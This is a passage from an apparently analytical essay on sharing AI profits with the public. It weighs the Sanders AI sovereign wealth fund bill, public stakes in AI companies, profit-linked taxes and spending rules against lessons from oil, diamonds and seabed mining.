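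The children's accounts have advanced further. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028, and new Treasury rules let rich donors add shares in their own companies if the gift goes through a charity. *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (Lake, 2026) describes a pledge of two million shares by Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, which has an AI division. At the end of November, SpaceX and Elon Musk promised two shares to every active account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*), worth $300 per child at the $150 a share implied by Shotwell's pledge. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in an interview that an Anthropic founder would also make a large gift (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*). He did not name the founder or give an amount, as EconoTimes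 noted.

A later Congress would find it harder to spend shares that belong to individual children than money in a common fund. But the donors decide what to give and when, adults get nothing, and two shares in one company are riskier than small stakes in many companies.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and each existing owner's fraction of the company would halve. The bill's definition of an AI business includes data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as large models. A company that also does other things would have 90 days to separate its AI business, and the share requirement would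 apply only to that part.

Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but the bill would also require companies to give the fund an equal number of shares whenever they later issued shares to investors or employees.

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it costs, so the company is now worth $110 billion. The new investors must receive shares worth $10 billion, or they would not buy, and the fund gets the same number of shares free. That leaves $90 billion for the older shares. The original private owners hold half of those, so their wealth falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, while the fund's rises to $55 billion. The private owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost. Norway avoids this problem by bearing the same share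 of an oil company's investment as it takes of the income. AI companies could avoid it by borrowing or by using retained profits, but the leading labs have relied heavily on selling shares.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. At most four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The fund would own half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes that founders use to keep control. Many private shareholders never vote, so the commission would probably win most shareholder votes even without a majority of the shares.

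The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. A court might decide that telling every lab to delay its next model violates this rule, and delaying only one lab would mostly help its rivals.

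Each year Congress could appropriate 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, for direct payments or for services such as health care and housing. Nobody would receive anything until Congress voted for it, and Congress could spend the whole amount on services.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The U.S. Senate record lists it only as introduced. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

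### What 5% and 50% would pay

The table assumes 342 million US residents, equal payments to all of them and constant share prices. The $800 billion is The Fulcrum's estimate of the value of 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The $7 trillion figure comes from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

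| Public stake | Value | Per resident if the fund pays out 5% a year | Per resident if it receives dividends of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | $0.62 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90.9 billion | $13 | $1.33 |
| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $117 | $12 |
| 50% of AI businesses | $7 trillion | $1,023 | $102 |

Sanders's office says the payment could be more than $1,000, which matches the third column. But the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. He acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay $350 billion to the private owners of the other half. The total of $700 billion is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 index paid in dividends in 2024.

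The last column uses a dividend closer to what large technology companies pay. At that rate, owning half of the AI industry would bring each resident about $100 a year. The commission might sell some shares to pay more, but each sale would reduce its votes. A fund that invested in many industries, as Alaska's does, could pay out close to 5% with less risk, but it would have little say over AI.

If AI shares lost half their value, the larger payment would fall from $1,023 to about $512. It would fall quickly because the bill averages the fund's value over one year, while Alaska averages over five. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but residents who had come to rely on the money would still lose half of it.

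Such losses might come at a less harmful time than in Botswana, whose diamond shares lose value just when the government is short of money. AI companies would probably be worth most if their products replaced many workers, which is also when people would most need the payments. The payments would still be small compared with lost wages. The magazine Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so even $350 billion a year would replace only about 3% of their pay.

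### Shares or a tax on profits

The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% public stake in a company would give the public 5% of what is left, or about 4% of the profit before tax, so it is worth roughly as much to the public as raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25%. A 50% stake would bring the public's total to about 60%, still less than the 78% that Norway takes from oil companies.

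Shares have some advantages over a higher tax. An unprofitable company pays no tax on profits, but its shares may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars because investors expect profits later. If the public received shares now, it would own part of those expected profits. A company can also cut its tax by reporting profits in a low-tax country, but its shareholders own the profits wherever it reports them. The majority owners of Congo's mines were able to withhold profits from a minority shareholder because they controlled the mines and bought the metal themselves. Withholding profits would be harder in an American company with many outside investors, who would lose money along with the public.

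Nobody knows which companies will earn the most from AI in 2040. A tax would apply to whichever ones did, but a gift of shares from today's leaders might leave the public with shares in the wrong companies. The Sanders bill deals with this by adding companies as they grow. But a company would lose half its shares as soon as its AI sales passed $200 million, so one with AI sales of $199 million would have a strong reason to stop growing.

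Much of the gain from AI may go to companies that use it, or to their customers through lower prices. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that if AI replaces human labour, taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue. Later, if AI systems produced most output and used much of it themselves, human consumption might be too small to tax, and governments might have to tax the AI systems directly.

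Korinek and Lockwood also consider taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A token tax would be easy to collect but, like a mineral royalty, would discourage some useful work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Roll Call. Either would raise money for the public without giving the government shareholder votes.

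### The state as owner and regulator

The most common objection to public shares is that the government would own companies it is supposed to regulate. DeHaven points out that the government also buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) warns that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The concern is more than theoretical, because the 5% talks became public days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a day after it lifted export controls on Anthropic. Prospect suggests that giving up 5% might be a good deal for OpenAI if it led to a ban on Chinese competitors or protection from regulation.

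The government's behaviour towards Intel gives this worry some support. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker recalled a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called other technology leaders, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, after the government took its stake in Intel. The speaker thought OpenAI wanted the government as its "chief salesperson".

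The government already has this conflict of interest to some extent, because its 21% tax gives it a larger share of these companies' profits than a 5% stake would. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is little to a government that spends trillions. Political pressure may matter more. Alaska's dividend gave voters a reason to resist cuts to their payments. If tens of millions of families owned AI shares, they might likewise resist rules that lowered the share price.

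A 50% stake would give the government a larger financial interest in the companies and the power to direct them, while a 5% stake would give it a reason to protect them but very little control. The strongest argument for the Sanders plan is therefore about power more than money. Wilkins and Tucker argue that the main question is whether the public will have any meaningful say while a few companies remake work and public debate. They note that public agencies own part of Volkswagen and Renault. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey thought AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, although respondents gave up nothing by saying so and few can have considered the details.

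Regulation could give the public a say without ownership. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, the technology scholars Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier prefer this approach, which governments already use for airlines and drug companies. Regulation would not share the profits, but a tax could.

Others object to the size of the transfer. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalisation (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The Hoover Institution argues that AI's value, unlike oil's, depends on continued innovation, which founders and investors may abandon if they expect to lose much of the reward. This concern applies especially to the rule on new share issues. A tax on shares that investors already own cannot undo their past investment, though they may fear that the government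 will take more later.

The courts might also stop the bill. A June post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called the plan unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not to compensate people for taxes. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity, so judges would have to decide whether a charge that companies can pay only in new voting shares is really a tax.

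Americans had a similar argument in 1935, when Congress created Social Security and considered investing its reserves in private companies. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported the programme, feared that this would put too much economic power in Washington. The Hoover Institution recounts how Congress restricted the reserves to government securities, and cites Canada's pension fund as a better way to handle the problem. The fund's professional directors invest more than C$700 billion, separately from the government's own money. Changing the law that governs the fund requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces, whereas Congress could change Sanders's commission with an ordinary law.

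In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Winston Ma (2026) also thinks good design can keep regulation and ownership apart. He would reinvest some of the proceeds in national capabilities instead of paying all of them to citizens. That would build public capital but give voters less reason to notice if the government spent the money badly.

### Sharing AI's gains between countries

Sanders's bill declares that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but its payments would go to people in the United States, who make up about 4% of humanity. If everyone in the world shared the same $350 billion, each person would receive about $43 a year, which is two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

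Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues describe three ways to share the benefits of AI internationally in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Countries or companies could share the money AI systems earn, access to the finished systems, or the resources needed to build them, such as computing power and data. Supporters want to speed up development in poorer countries, help those countries make their own technological choices, or gain allies for international rules on AI.

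Each option suits some of these aims better than others. Suppose a rich country wants to help a poor one improve its health service. Free access to a good model could help doctors within weeks, but the supplier could withdraw it or raise the price later. A local data centre would give the recipient more independence, though it would need electricity, engineers and a steady supply of new chips. It could also help a hostile government build dangerous systems, so the leading AI countries are reluctant to share their best hardware. Money is the most flexible form of help, since the recipient could spend it on clinics that have nothing to do with AI. But money can disappear, as it did in Congo, and the payer gets less in return than a company that gains new users by offering free access.

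The United Nations has concentrated on building AI capacity. In 2024 its expert advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and trained people. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, about 7% of the value of OpenAI's possible gift to the American government. Contributions would be voluntary, and the fund would have no claim on AI profits. It could still be useful, since a modest grant may be enough to train engineers or collect data in a neglected language.

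### The seabed as common property

Governments have tried once already to share a new industry's profits with all of humanity before anyone had earned them. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, declared the seabed beyond national limits and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there and share the proceeds fairly among countries.

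The convention also planned an international mining company, called the Enterprise. A private or state-backed company that wanted a site would have to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one and reserve it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. A company that made the division very uneven would risk being left with the worse site.

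Member states were to lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners had to sell it their technology on fair terms. The Enterprise could also mine in joint ventures. Later rules for two other kinds of seabed deposit let a company offer the Enterprise shares in place of a reserved site. The Enterprise would receive at least 20% of the venture, half of it free, and could buy another 30%. In principle, this let the world work up to half ownership, as Botswana did with De Beers.

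The United States refused to sign the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. President Ronald Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, limits on production and a decision-making system that he thought gave rich countries too little influence. Most of the companies able to mine the seabed were based in these three countries, so the convention divided the profits of an industry without the agreement of its main investors.

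In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules to bring in rich countries that had not joined. The new agreement removed the duty to transfer technology, the production limits and the requirement that states finance the Enterprise's first mine. It required the Enterprise to begin through joint ventures and gave the largest economies more power to block decisions. Britain, Germany and most other rich countries then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but its Senate never ratified the convention.

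The Enterprise has never mined anything. By the end of its 2025 meetings, the Authority had not agreed on rules for commercial mining, partly because a growing number of governments wanted a pause to protect deep-sea life. Some of the reserved sites went to The Metals Company, a Canadian business, through contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Sponsorship gives these small states some income, but not the ownership of an international company that developing countries had hoped for.

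The shared income might also be small. An early proposal at the Authority was a royalty of 2% of the metal's value, rising to 6%. If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year, the higher rate would raise $60 million. Each of the Authority's roughly 170 members would get about $350,000 if the money were divided equally.

In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for areas beyond national limits. The Metals Company applied five days later. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state could exploit these minerals outside the convention. The United States holds that a country that never joined the convention is not bound by its mining rules. In July the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether licence holders were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 the United States let companies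 apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company asked for an area more than twice as large as before.

The 1980 law once contained its own plan for sharing. It taxed seabed minerals at about 0.75% of the metal's value and set any revenue aside for other countries in case the United States joined a treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before any commercial mining had taken place.

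The 1994 concessions on seabed mining won over most rich countries but did not bind the United States, which later chose to license mining on its own. An international claim on AI profits would need American consent even more, because many of the leading companies are under American law and can operate without a licence from an international body. The seabed treaty could offer miners a legal title that other countries would recognise. For AI, other governments would have to offer something else, such as access to their markets or a promise not to tax the same profits separately.

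## How far the mineral lessons apply to AI

The seabed treaty declared who owned the minerals before governments argued about the profits, but no law gives the public a similar title to AI. Unlike an oil field, an AI model can be moved and doesn't run out. AI models also have no common market price, as oil does. Some of these differences weaken the case for copying mineral contracts, and others only change which contract is worth copying.

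### Who has a claim

Botswana's 1967 minerals law settled who owned the diamonds De Beers was mining. A public claim on AI rests on arguments rather than a law like this, and each argument favours different people.

The tax attorney Andrew Leahey treats human knowledge as a shared deposit that AI companies mine. Leahey would tax a model on its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, as a state taxes barrels of oil, and pay the money into a national fund. But training a model on a book doesn't use the book up, as burning oil does. The people who wrote the training data live all over the world, so an American fund has no better claim to the money than a Nigerian one. The tax would also raise far less than Leahey promises. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, the top of the suggested range, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000, not tens of millions of dollars.

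Taxpayers paid for much of the university research behind modern AI, which gives them a different kind of claim. But governments let anyone use that research royalty-free, as they did with the research behind the internet.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the harms AI causes. Some people pay higher electricity bills because they live near data centres, some find that companies have trained models on their work, and some lose their jobs to AI. These people usually don't share in the profit, and most never agreed to any of it. This is a good argument for compensating them, but it is little help in deciding how to divide the remaining profit, which could be much larger or smaller than their losses.

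The public loses less money by not owning AI than one might expect, because a state can tax a company whose product it never owned. Norway gets most of its oil revenue from a tax. Ownership matters more when a government wants free shares, as in the Sanders bill, or wants to refuse a company permission to operate. Even then, a government controls other things AI companies need, including land, grid connections and its own contracts.

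### What can move

A mine can't leave the country, but an AI company can register its model abroad and charge its own subsidiaries to use it. Suppose a foreign company sells $100 of AI services in Britain. Its British subsidiary spends $25 on staff and computing, pays the parent a $70 licence fee and reports a profit of $5. A 25% tax on that profit raises $1.25. A 3% tax on revenue would raise $3, and a 30% tax on the licence fee as it left the country would raise $21.

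*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country where AI rent worth about 13% of national output leaves every year and ordinary company tax collects almost none of it. A 15% tax on income from robots raises 1.5% of output, because robots have to be located where they work, but it doesn't reach the AI rent. A 10% levy on AI revenue brings total tax revenue from capital to 3.7% of output, and a 30% tax on licence fees brings it to 4%. In the model, moving the servers abroad makes no difference in the long run.

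The size of the rent is an assumption in this model, so the ranking of the taxes is more useful than the percentages. The two taxes that work are hard to impose. Tax treaties cap the tax rates on licence fees, and the United States has fought other countries' taxes on digital revenue. Like a royalty, a revenue levy is charged regardless of costs, and customers may pay it through higher prices.

Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like a mine, since they can't move once built. But most of the rent goes to whoever owns the model or designs the chips. Their hosts often bargain badly too. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* describes American states and towns competing secretively for sites and rushing through talks on power and tax breaks. According to Trellis' *The hyperscalers dilemma*, states and utility regulators have begun to ask for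 more in return for power and permits, and a proposed Colorado law would have required large data centres to buy only renewable power from new sources. The article also cites an official estimate that households will pay $700 billion more for electricity as utilities expand. A host should probably make data centres cover the cost of their own power supply before it thinks about a share of AI profits.

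The country where the companies and their owners are based has much more to tax. Wossnig finds that this country's main problem is inequality at home, which it can reduce by taxing wealth, dividends and capital gains because the owners are residents. Heavy taxes could drive the companies away, but the country doesn't have to pursue licence fees across a border.

### Do the leading companies keep the value they create?

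An AI company's lead lasts only until someone else trains a model that is as good, whereas oil that is cheap to extract from a field stays cheap to extract, and no rival can copy the Jwaneng diamond mine.

Investors are betting on very durable profits. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) estimates how much revenue would justify the prices investors paid this spring, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. If investors want a 15% return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, the two need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year within ten years. If investors accept a 10% return and the companies keep 40%, $733 billion is enough. In the more demanding case, about three quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year.

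Anthropic's accounts show that it keeps more of its revenue than it used to. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company earned about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 in the June quarter of 2026. Its operating profit that quarter, after the cost of training new models, was $974 million, or 8% of revenue. At that pace, it would be about $3.9 billion a year, compared with the $72 billion that Norway's government alone expects from petroleum in 2026.

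Other evidence points to pressure on prices. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform, where the number of OpenAI tokens used nearly doubled from June to July 2026 but their value at published prices grew by only about 15%. The average price of a token therefore fell by about 40%, perhaps partly because customers chose cheaper models. Models with freely downloadable weights reached 29% of the platform's volume by July, though they still need expensive computers to run, and their makers might stop giving them away. Cloud companies also take a share of revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16% on those sales.

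If the AI market turns out to be competitive, customers will get most of the gain through lower prices, leaving little profit to share. Nayebi (2026) notes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that opening up a concentrated market may make it fairer but leaves a smaller pool of profit for the government to tax. Cheap AI would be good for most people, but it would do much less for those whose jobs had disappeared.

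Falling prices are also a reason to avoid charging a fixed sum per token. Wossnig cites a critic's estimate that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a charge of 10 cents is a 1% tax. A year later, at that rate, they would cost 5 cents, and the same charge would be a 200% tax.

### Saving income that may not run out

A government can sell its oil only once, but running an AI model doesn't use it up, so the usual reason for saving the income is weaker. How much a government should save depends on how long the income will last. Suppose a country receives $100 billion a year and can earn 3% after inflation on its savings, as Norway's finance ministry assumes. If the income lasts ten years, the country can spend about $26 billion a year for ever. If it lasts thirty years, the country can spend about $59 billion a year, and if it never stops, the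 country can spend the whole $100 billion.

Nobody knows how long a country's income from AI will last. The technology may last indefinitely, but one company's or country's lead could end sooner than an oilfield would run out. A government should therefore save a good part of any sudden gain until it knows more. Saving also protects public services when revenue falls, as Botswana's did in 2024.

South Korea already has to make this choice. Demand for AI has brought record profits to its chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and in July the government said it would put some of the extra tax revenue into a fund for infrastructure, AI and chip projects, and help for young people (Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*). *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that the fund plans to spend 38.97 trillion won ($29.6 billion) next year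 and has about 129 trillion won in reserves. That is about 30% of the reserves, whereas Norway's guideline is 3%. At 30% a year, the fund will spread a boom over a few years but won't provide a permanent income.

### Finding the profit

An official who wants to tax oil can count barrels and look up the price, but how much Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 depends on the measure used. Lorica reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, caused mainly by a change in the accounting value of its convertible financing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an operating profit in the second quarter and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

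Rent is even harder to identify, because it is only the profit left after investors have received a normal return. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A 10% return on everything it raised would be $14 billion a year, well above its current operating profit, so by that measure it earns no rent. A 10% return on the $10 billion it has used would be only $1 billion, and most of the profit would count as rent.

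*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes taxing rents above a benchmark and leaving ordinary investment in AI alone. One of its suggested benchmarks is a company's profit before it adopted AI. That could work for a bank with decades of financial records, but a company founded to build AI has no earlier profit to compare against.

Another approach is Norway's, which lets oil companies deduct investment at once and taxes them later, when the investment pays off. A company that reinvested all its income would owe little for years. The delay does Norway no harm, because the platform will still be in Norwegian waters when the oil flows. An AI company, however, could deduct the cost of training a model in one country and then transfer the model to another before it earned anything. The first country would need to tax the transfer at a fair price,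 and there may be no comparable sale from which to estimate that price.

Dealings between related companies are a more familiar problem. Peterson notes that some of the AI companies' investors also sell them computing power. Such an investor could gain from a high price for computing even if it reduced the AI company's profit, much as the foreign partners in Congo's mines gained from expensive loans and contractors. Tax officials are better placed than Congo's auditors were, because they can compare the price with what cloud companies charge many other customers for similar services.

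### Does the obsolescing bargain run backwards?

A mining company's bargaining position is weakest just after it has built the mine, whereas an AI supplier's may be strongest after its customers have adopted the product. If a tax office has rebuilt its systems around one company's model, dismissed some of its staff and lost the knowledge of how it used to do the work, it can't easily refuse a higher price. The supplier's next model may also be better, which would make refusing harder still. In that case, a government will get its best terms before it signs.

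But AI companies have made commitments too. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, around 80% of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. A company with such bills can't afford to lose a large market or have its power cut off. The old bargain therefore still applies to its data centres, but less strongly than to a mine, because chips become outdated within several years and the host has to keep the company willing to reinvest.

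Which side gains power probably depends most on how many suppliers there are. A government that can switch to another supplier's model within months has little to fear from any one supplier. These claims are inferred from how the deals work, and there is not yet much of a record to check them against.

### "Sovereign AI" and the fight for sovereign oil

Many governments are trying to avoid dependence by buying what companies call sovereign AI: local data centres, clouds that keep data inside the country, and models for national languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these offers with the deals that Western oil companies made in the Middle East in the twentieth century.

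Oil and AI companies use similar sales language. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the modern nation. The chipmaker NVIDIA also talks of partnership, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every country needs sovereign AI. Yew and colleagues are more interested in who could check the companies. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company turned disputes over profits into disputes over royalty formulas, which its accountants understood better than anyone else. In the 1970s, new contracts gave producing countries formal ownership, but they often had little more than "token authority" because they lacked the skill to examine operations.

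Training did not solve this, because oil companies mostly taught local workers to run their machines and kept engineering and research elsewhere. Yew and colleagues see the same risk in NVIDIA's programmes, which have trained more than 100,000 developers in India. NVIDIA's software for building models is free to try, but a commercial licence starts at $4,500 a year per chip. At that price, licences for a national data centre with 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year, and its engineers would have learned a system that works best with NVIDIA's chips. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much knowledge a country gains that it could still use if it switched suppliers.

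The comparison has a large gap, which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies paid for something the country already had, while AI companies are selling the country something it lacks. Saudi Arabia could demand a larger share of Aramco's profits because Aramco needed Saudi oil. A country that buys chips from NVIDIA is a customer, and customers don't normally receive a share of the seller's profit. Yew and colleagues try to narrow the gap by treating data as a national resource, citing the United Nations' 1962 resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. This gives a country some bargaining power over scarce data, such as health records or recordings of a rare language, but much less over data that companies can find elsewhere.

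The study also relies on company statements and historical parallels, and it doesn't measure whether buyers of sovereign AI have done badly. Its strongest point is about skill, and it is supported by Botswana's experience, where officials became better negotiators after years on the boards of Debswana and De Beers.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the comparison with oil to warn that advanced AI could create an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a sympathetic reply, proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot as part of the answer.

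The argument assumes AI that can do almost every job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies then stop hiring, and most people lose their wages. This is a strong assumption, and the rest of the argument weakens if many jobs remain. Critics of the essay have replied that AI this capable would bring other dangers sooner, such as a coup or a loss of control over the AI. Drago and Laine answer that a coup becomes easier once nobody depends on people's work.

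Governments would not automatically be able to live on taxes from AI companies the way oil states live on oil. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) points out that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so their deficits grow when income moves from workers to owners. Taxes take about a third of the cost of employing a worker in rich countries, according to Wossnig, while Nayebi puts the effective federal tax on American corporate profits at 14.5%. If $100 of wages became $100 of profit at those rates, the government would lose more than half of its revenue from that $100. A state could therefore become poorer during automation unless it first changed its taxes, whereas finding oil makes a state richer.

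Drago and Laine's central claim is that states build schools and hospitals because healthy, educated people pay more tax, so the spending stops earning a return if people stop paying. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on tokens, makes the same argument and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by whether rulers feared a revolt.

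Fear of revolt is therefore a second reason for a ruler to spend money on people, and elections are a third. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that fear, because a government with automated police and drones would depend less on its citizens' obedience. They accept that good institutions allowed Norway to escape the resource curse, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape a similar curse from AI. But few countries are governed as well as Norway.

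The accountability experiments address only part of this. In Ghana and Uganda, people were as willing to demand scrutiny of oil money as of taxes, and in Indonesia, information about spending seemed to have some of the same effect as taxation. So people might keep watching a government funded by AI revenue. But the intelligence curse is about whether the government would still have to listen to them, and none of the experiments tested that. The evidence that oil helped dictators stay in power after 1980 is more relevant to that question, and it is less reassuring.

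The argument is therefore most convincing for dictatorships and weakest for established democracies, where voters can remove a government whether or not they pay income tax. But nobody has seen a democracy in which most people had no economic role. Even in Norway, where the oil fund provides a quarter of the government's budget, people still work and pay high taxes.

*Position* concludes that governments should pass an AI tax now, while they still have a reason to. Acting early makes sense, but a law alone would give little protection, as happened in Chad, which passed a good law before the oil money arrived.

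### Five designs, and where each would work

Shares with board seats and audit rights are the mineral design closest to the American proposals. A public shareholder could see contracts between an AI company and the investors who supply its computing, which a tax inspector might learn about only years later. This requires directors who understand the business, a legal right to see those contracts, and enough votes to influence decisions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, so a public stake in ordinary shares would not give the public control. Similarly, Congo's 32% of Sicomines let its directors object to a decision but not stop it. A modest stake with strong audit rights is worth having for the information, but it would be a poor main source of money.

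A tax that rises with profit would suit AI better. Under Botswana's formula for mining companies, an AI company with an 8% margin like Anthropic's would pay only the minimum rate of 22%. At a 40% margin it would pay 32.5%, and at 60% it would pay 45%, so the rate would rise automatically with a windfall. Taxing profit also avoids the need to predict years in advance which part of the AI industry will do best. South Korea, for example, collected its windfall from memory-chip makers through taxes.

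Nayebi's estimates suggest that a moderate increase in the government's share of AI income would substantially lower the productivity gains needed to fund payments to citizens. To pay every American adult $12,000 a year, AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are today if the government took 14.5% of the income from them. If it took 33%, a factor of 3.2 would be enough. But these estimates assume that companies would invest just as much if the government took more. The tax also depends on auditors who can check costs and licence fees. Without them, costs can be inflated, as investment costs were in Congo. The tax is still the best of the five designs for a country that hosts AI companies.

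A fund with a spending rule would also suit AI, mainly because AI revenue is likely to be volatile. The rule needs a spending limit that the government of the day can't change alone, and Botswana had no such limit. The fund should also hold many kinds of assets, since a fund that held only AI shares would lose value just as AI tax revenue fell. South Korea's fund will be an early test. Its managers can adjust spending on existing programmes by up to 20%, but a fiscal researcher told Kim that a new programme would need parliament's approval.

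The ruling party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, wants such a programme, a national dividend or "K-Bonus", when household incomes have fallen 2.1% after inflation. Analysts have discussed paying each person about 150,000 won ($114). The opposition calls it vote-buying and "a bill sent to future generations". A single payment of that size might help some families a little, but it would hardly give people a reason to defend the fund. A regular dividend could give them one, provided it was paid from the fund's returns and not its capital. The main danger is that politicians will use savings to pay larger dividends, as Alaska's have repeatedly tried to do. Dividends are a good way to reduce poverty, especially if wages fall, but they are unproven as a way to protect a fund.

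An independent trust is the most fragile design. It works best when a government can't reach its assets, the people it serves can sue it, and its income doesn't depend on the company it is meant to restrain. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't meet the last condition, and neither did Ok Tedi's trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A trust is most useful for people whom no treasury represents, such as the poor in countries without AI companies. Even then, its fund should be diversified and its beneficiaries should have rights they can enforce.

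Most of these designs assume a country with AI companies to tax. Others have to adapt them.

| Design | Country with AI companies | Country with data centres | Country with only users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and audit rights | A modest stake, mainly for information | A stake in the data centre, which earns little of the rent | Shares bought at the market price |
| Profit-linked tax | The main source of revenue | Useful for local profits, after power costs | A levy on AI revenue or licence fees |
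| Fund with a spending rule | Useful for volatile tax revenue | Useful only if local revenue is large | Useful for investing ordinary savings |
| Dividends | Affordable if large profits arrive | Lower electricity bills may help more | A rebate paid from the levy |
| Independent trust | A way to give money to people abroad | A local fund that residents can sue | Depends on foreign donors |

Countries that contribute only users to the AI industry can buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's fund does, but the share price already includes the profits investors expect. They earn more than a normal return only if the companies do better than expected. To collect any of the rent itself, these countries have to tax foreign companies' sales or licence fees. A company could respond by leaving a small market, since it loses little by withdrawing from a country that provides 1% of its revenue. Thirty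 such countries acting together would put 30% of its revenue at risk, and a company with Anthropic's fixed costs could hardly afford to lose that.
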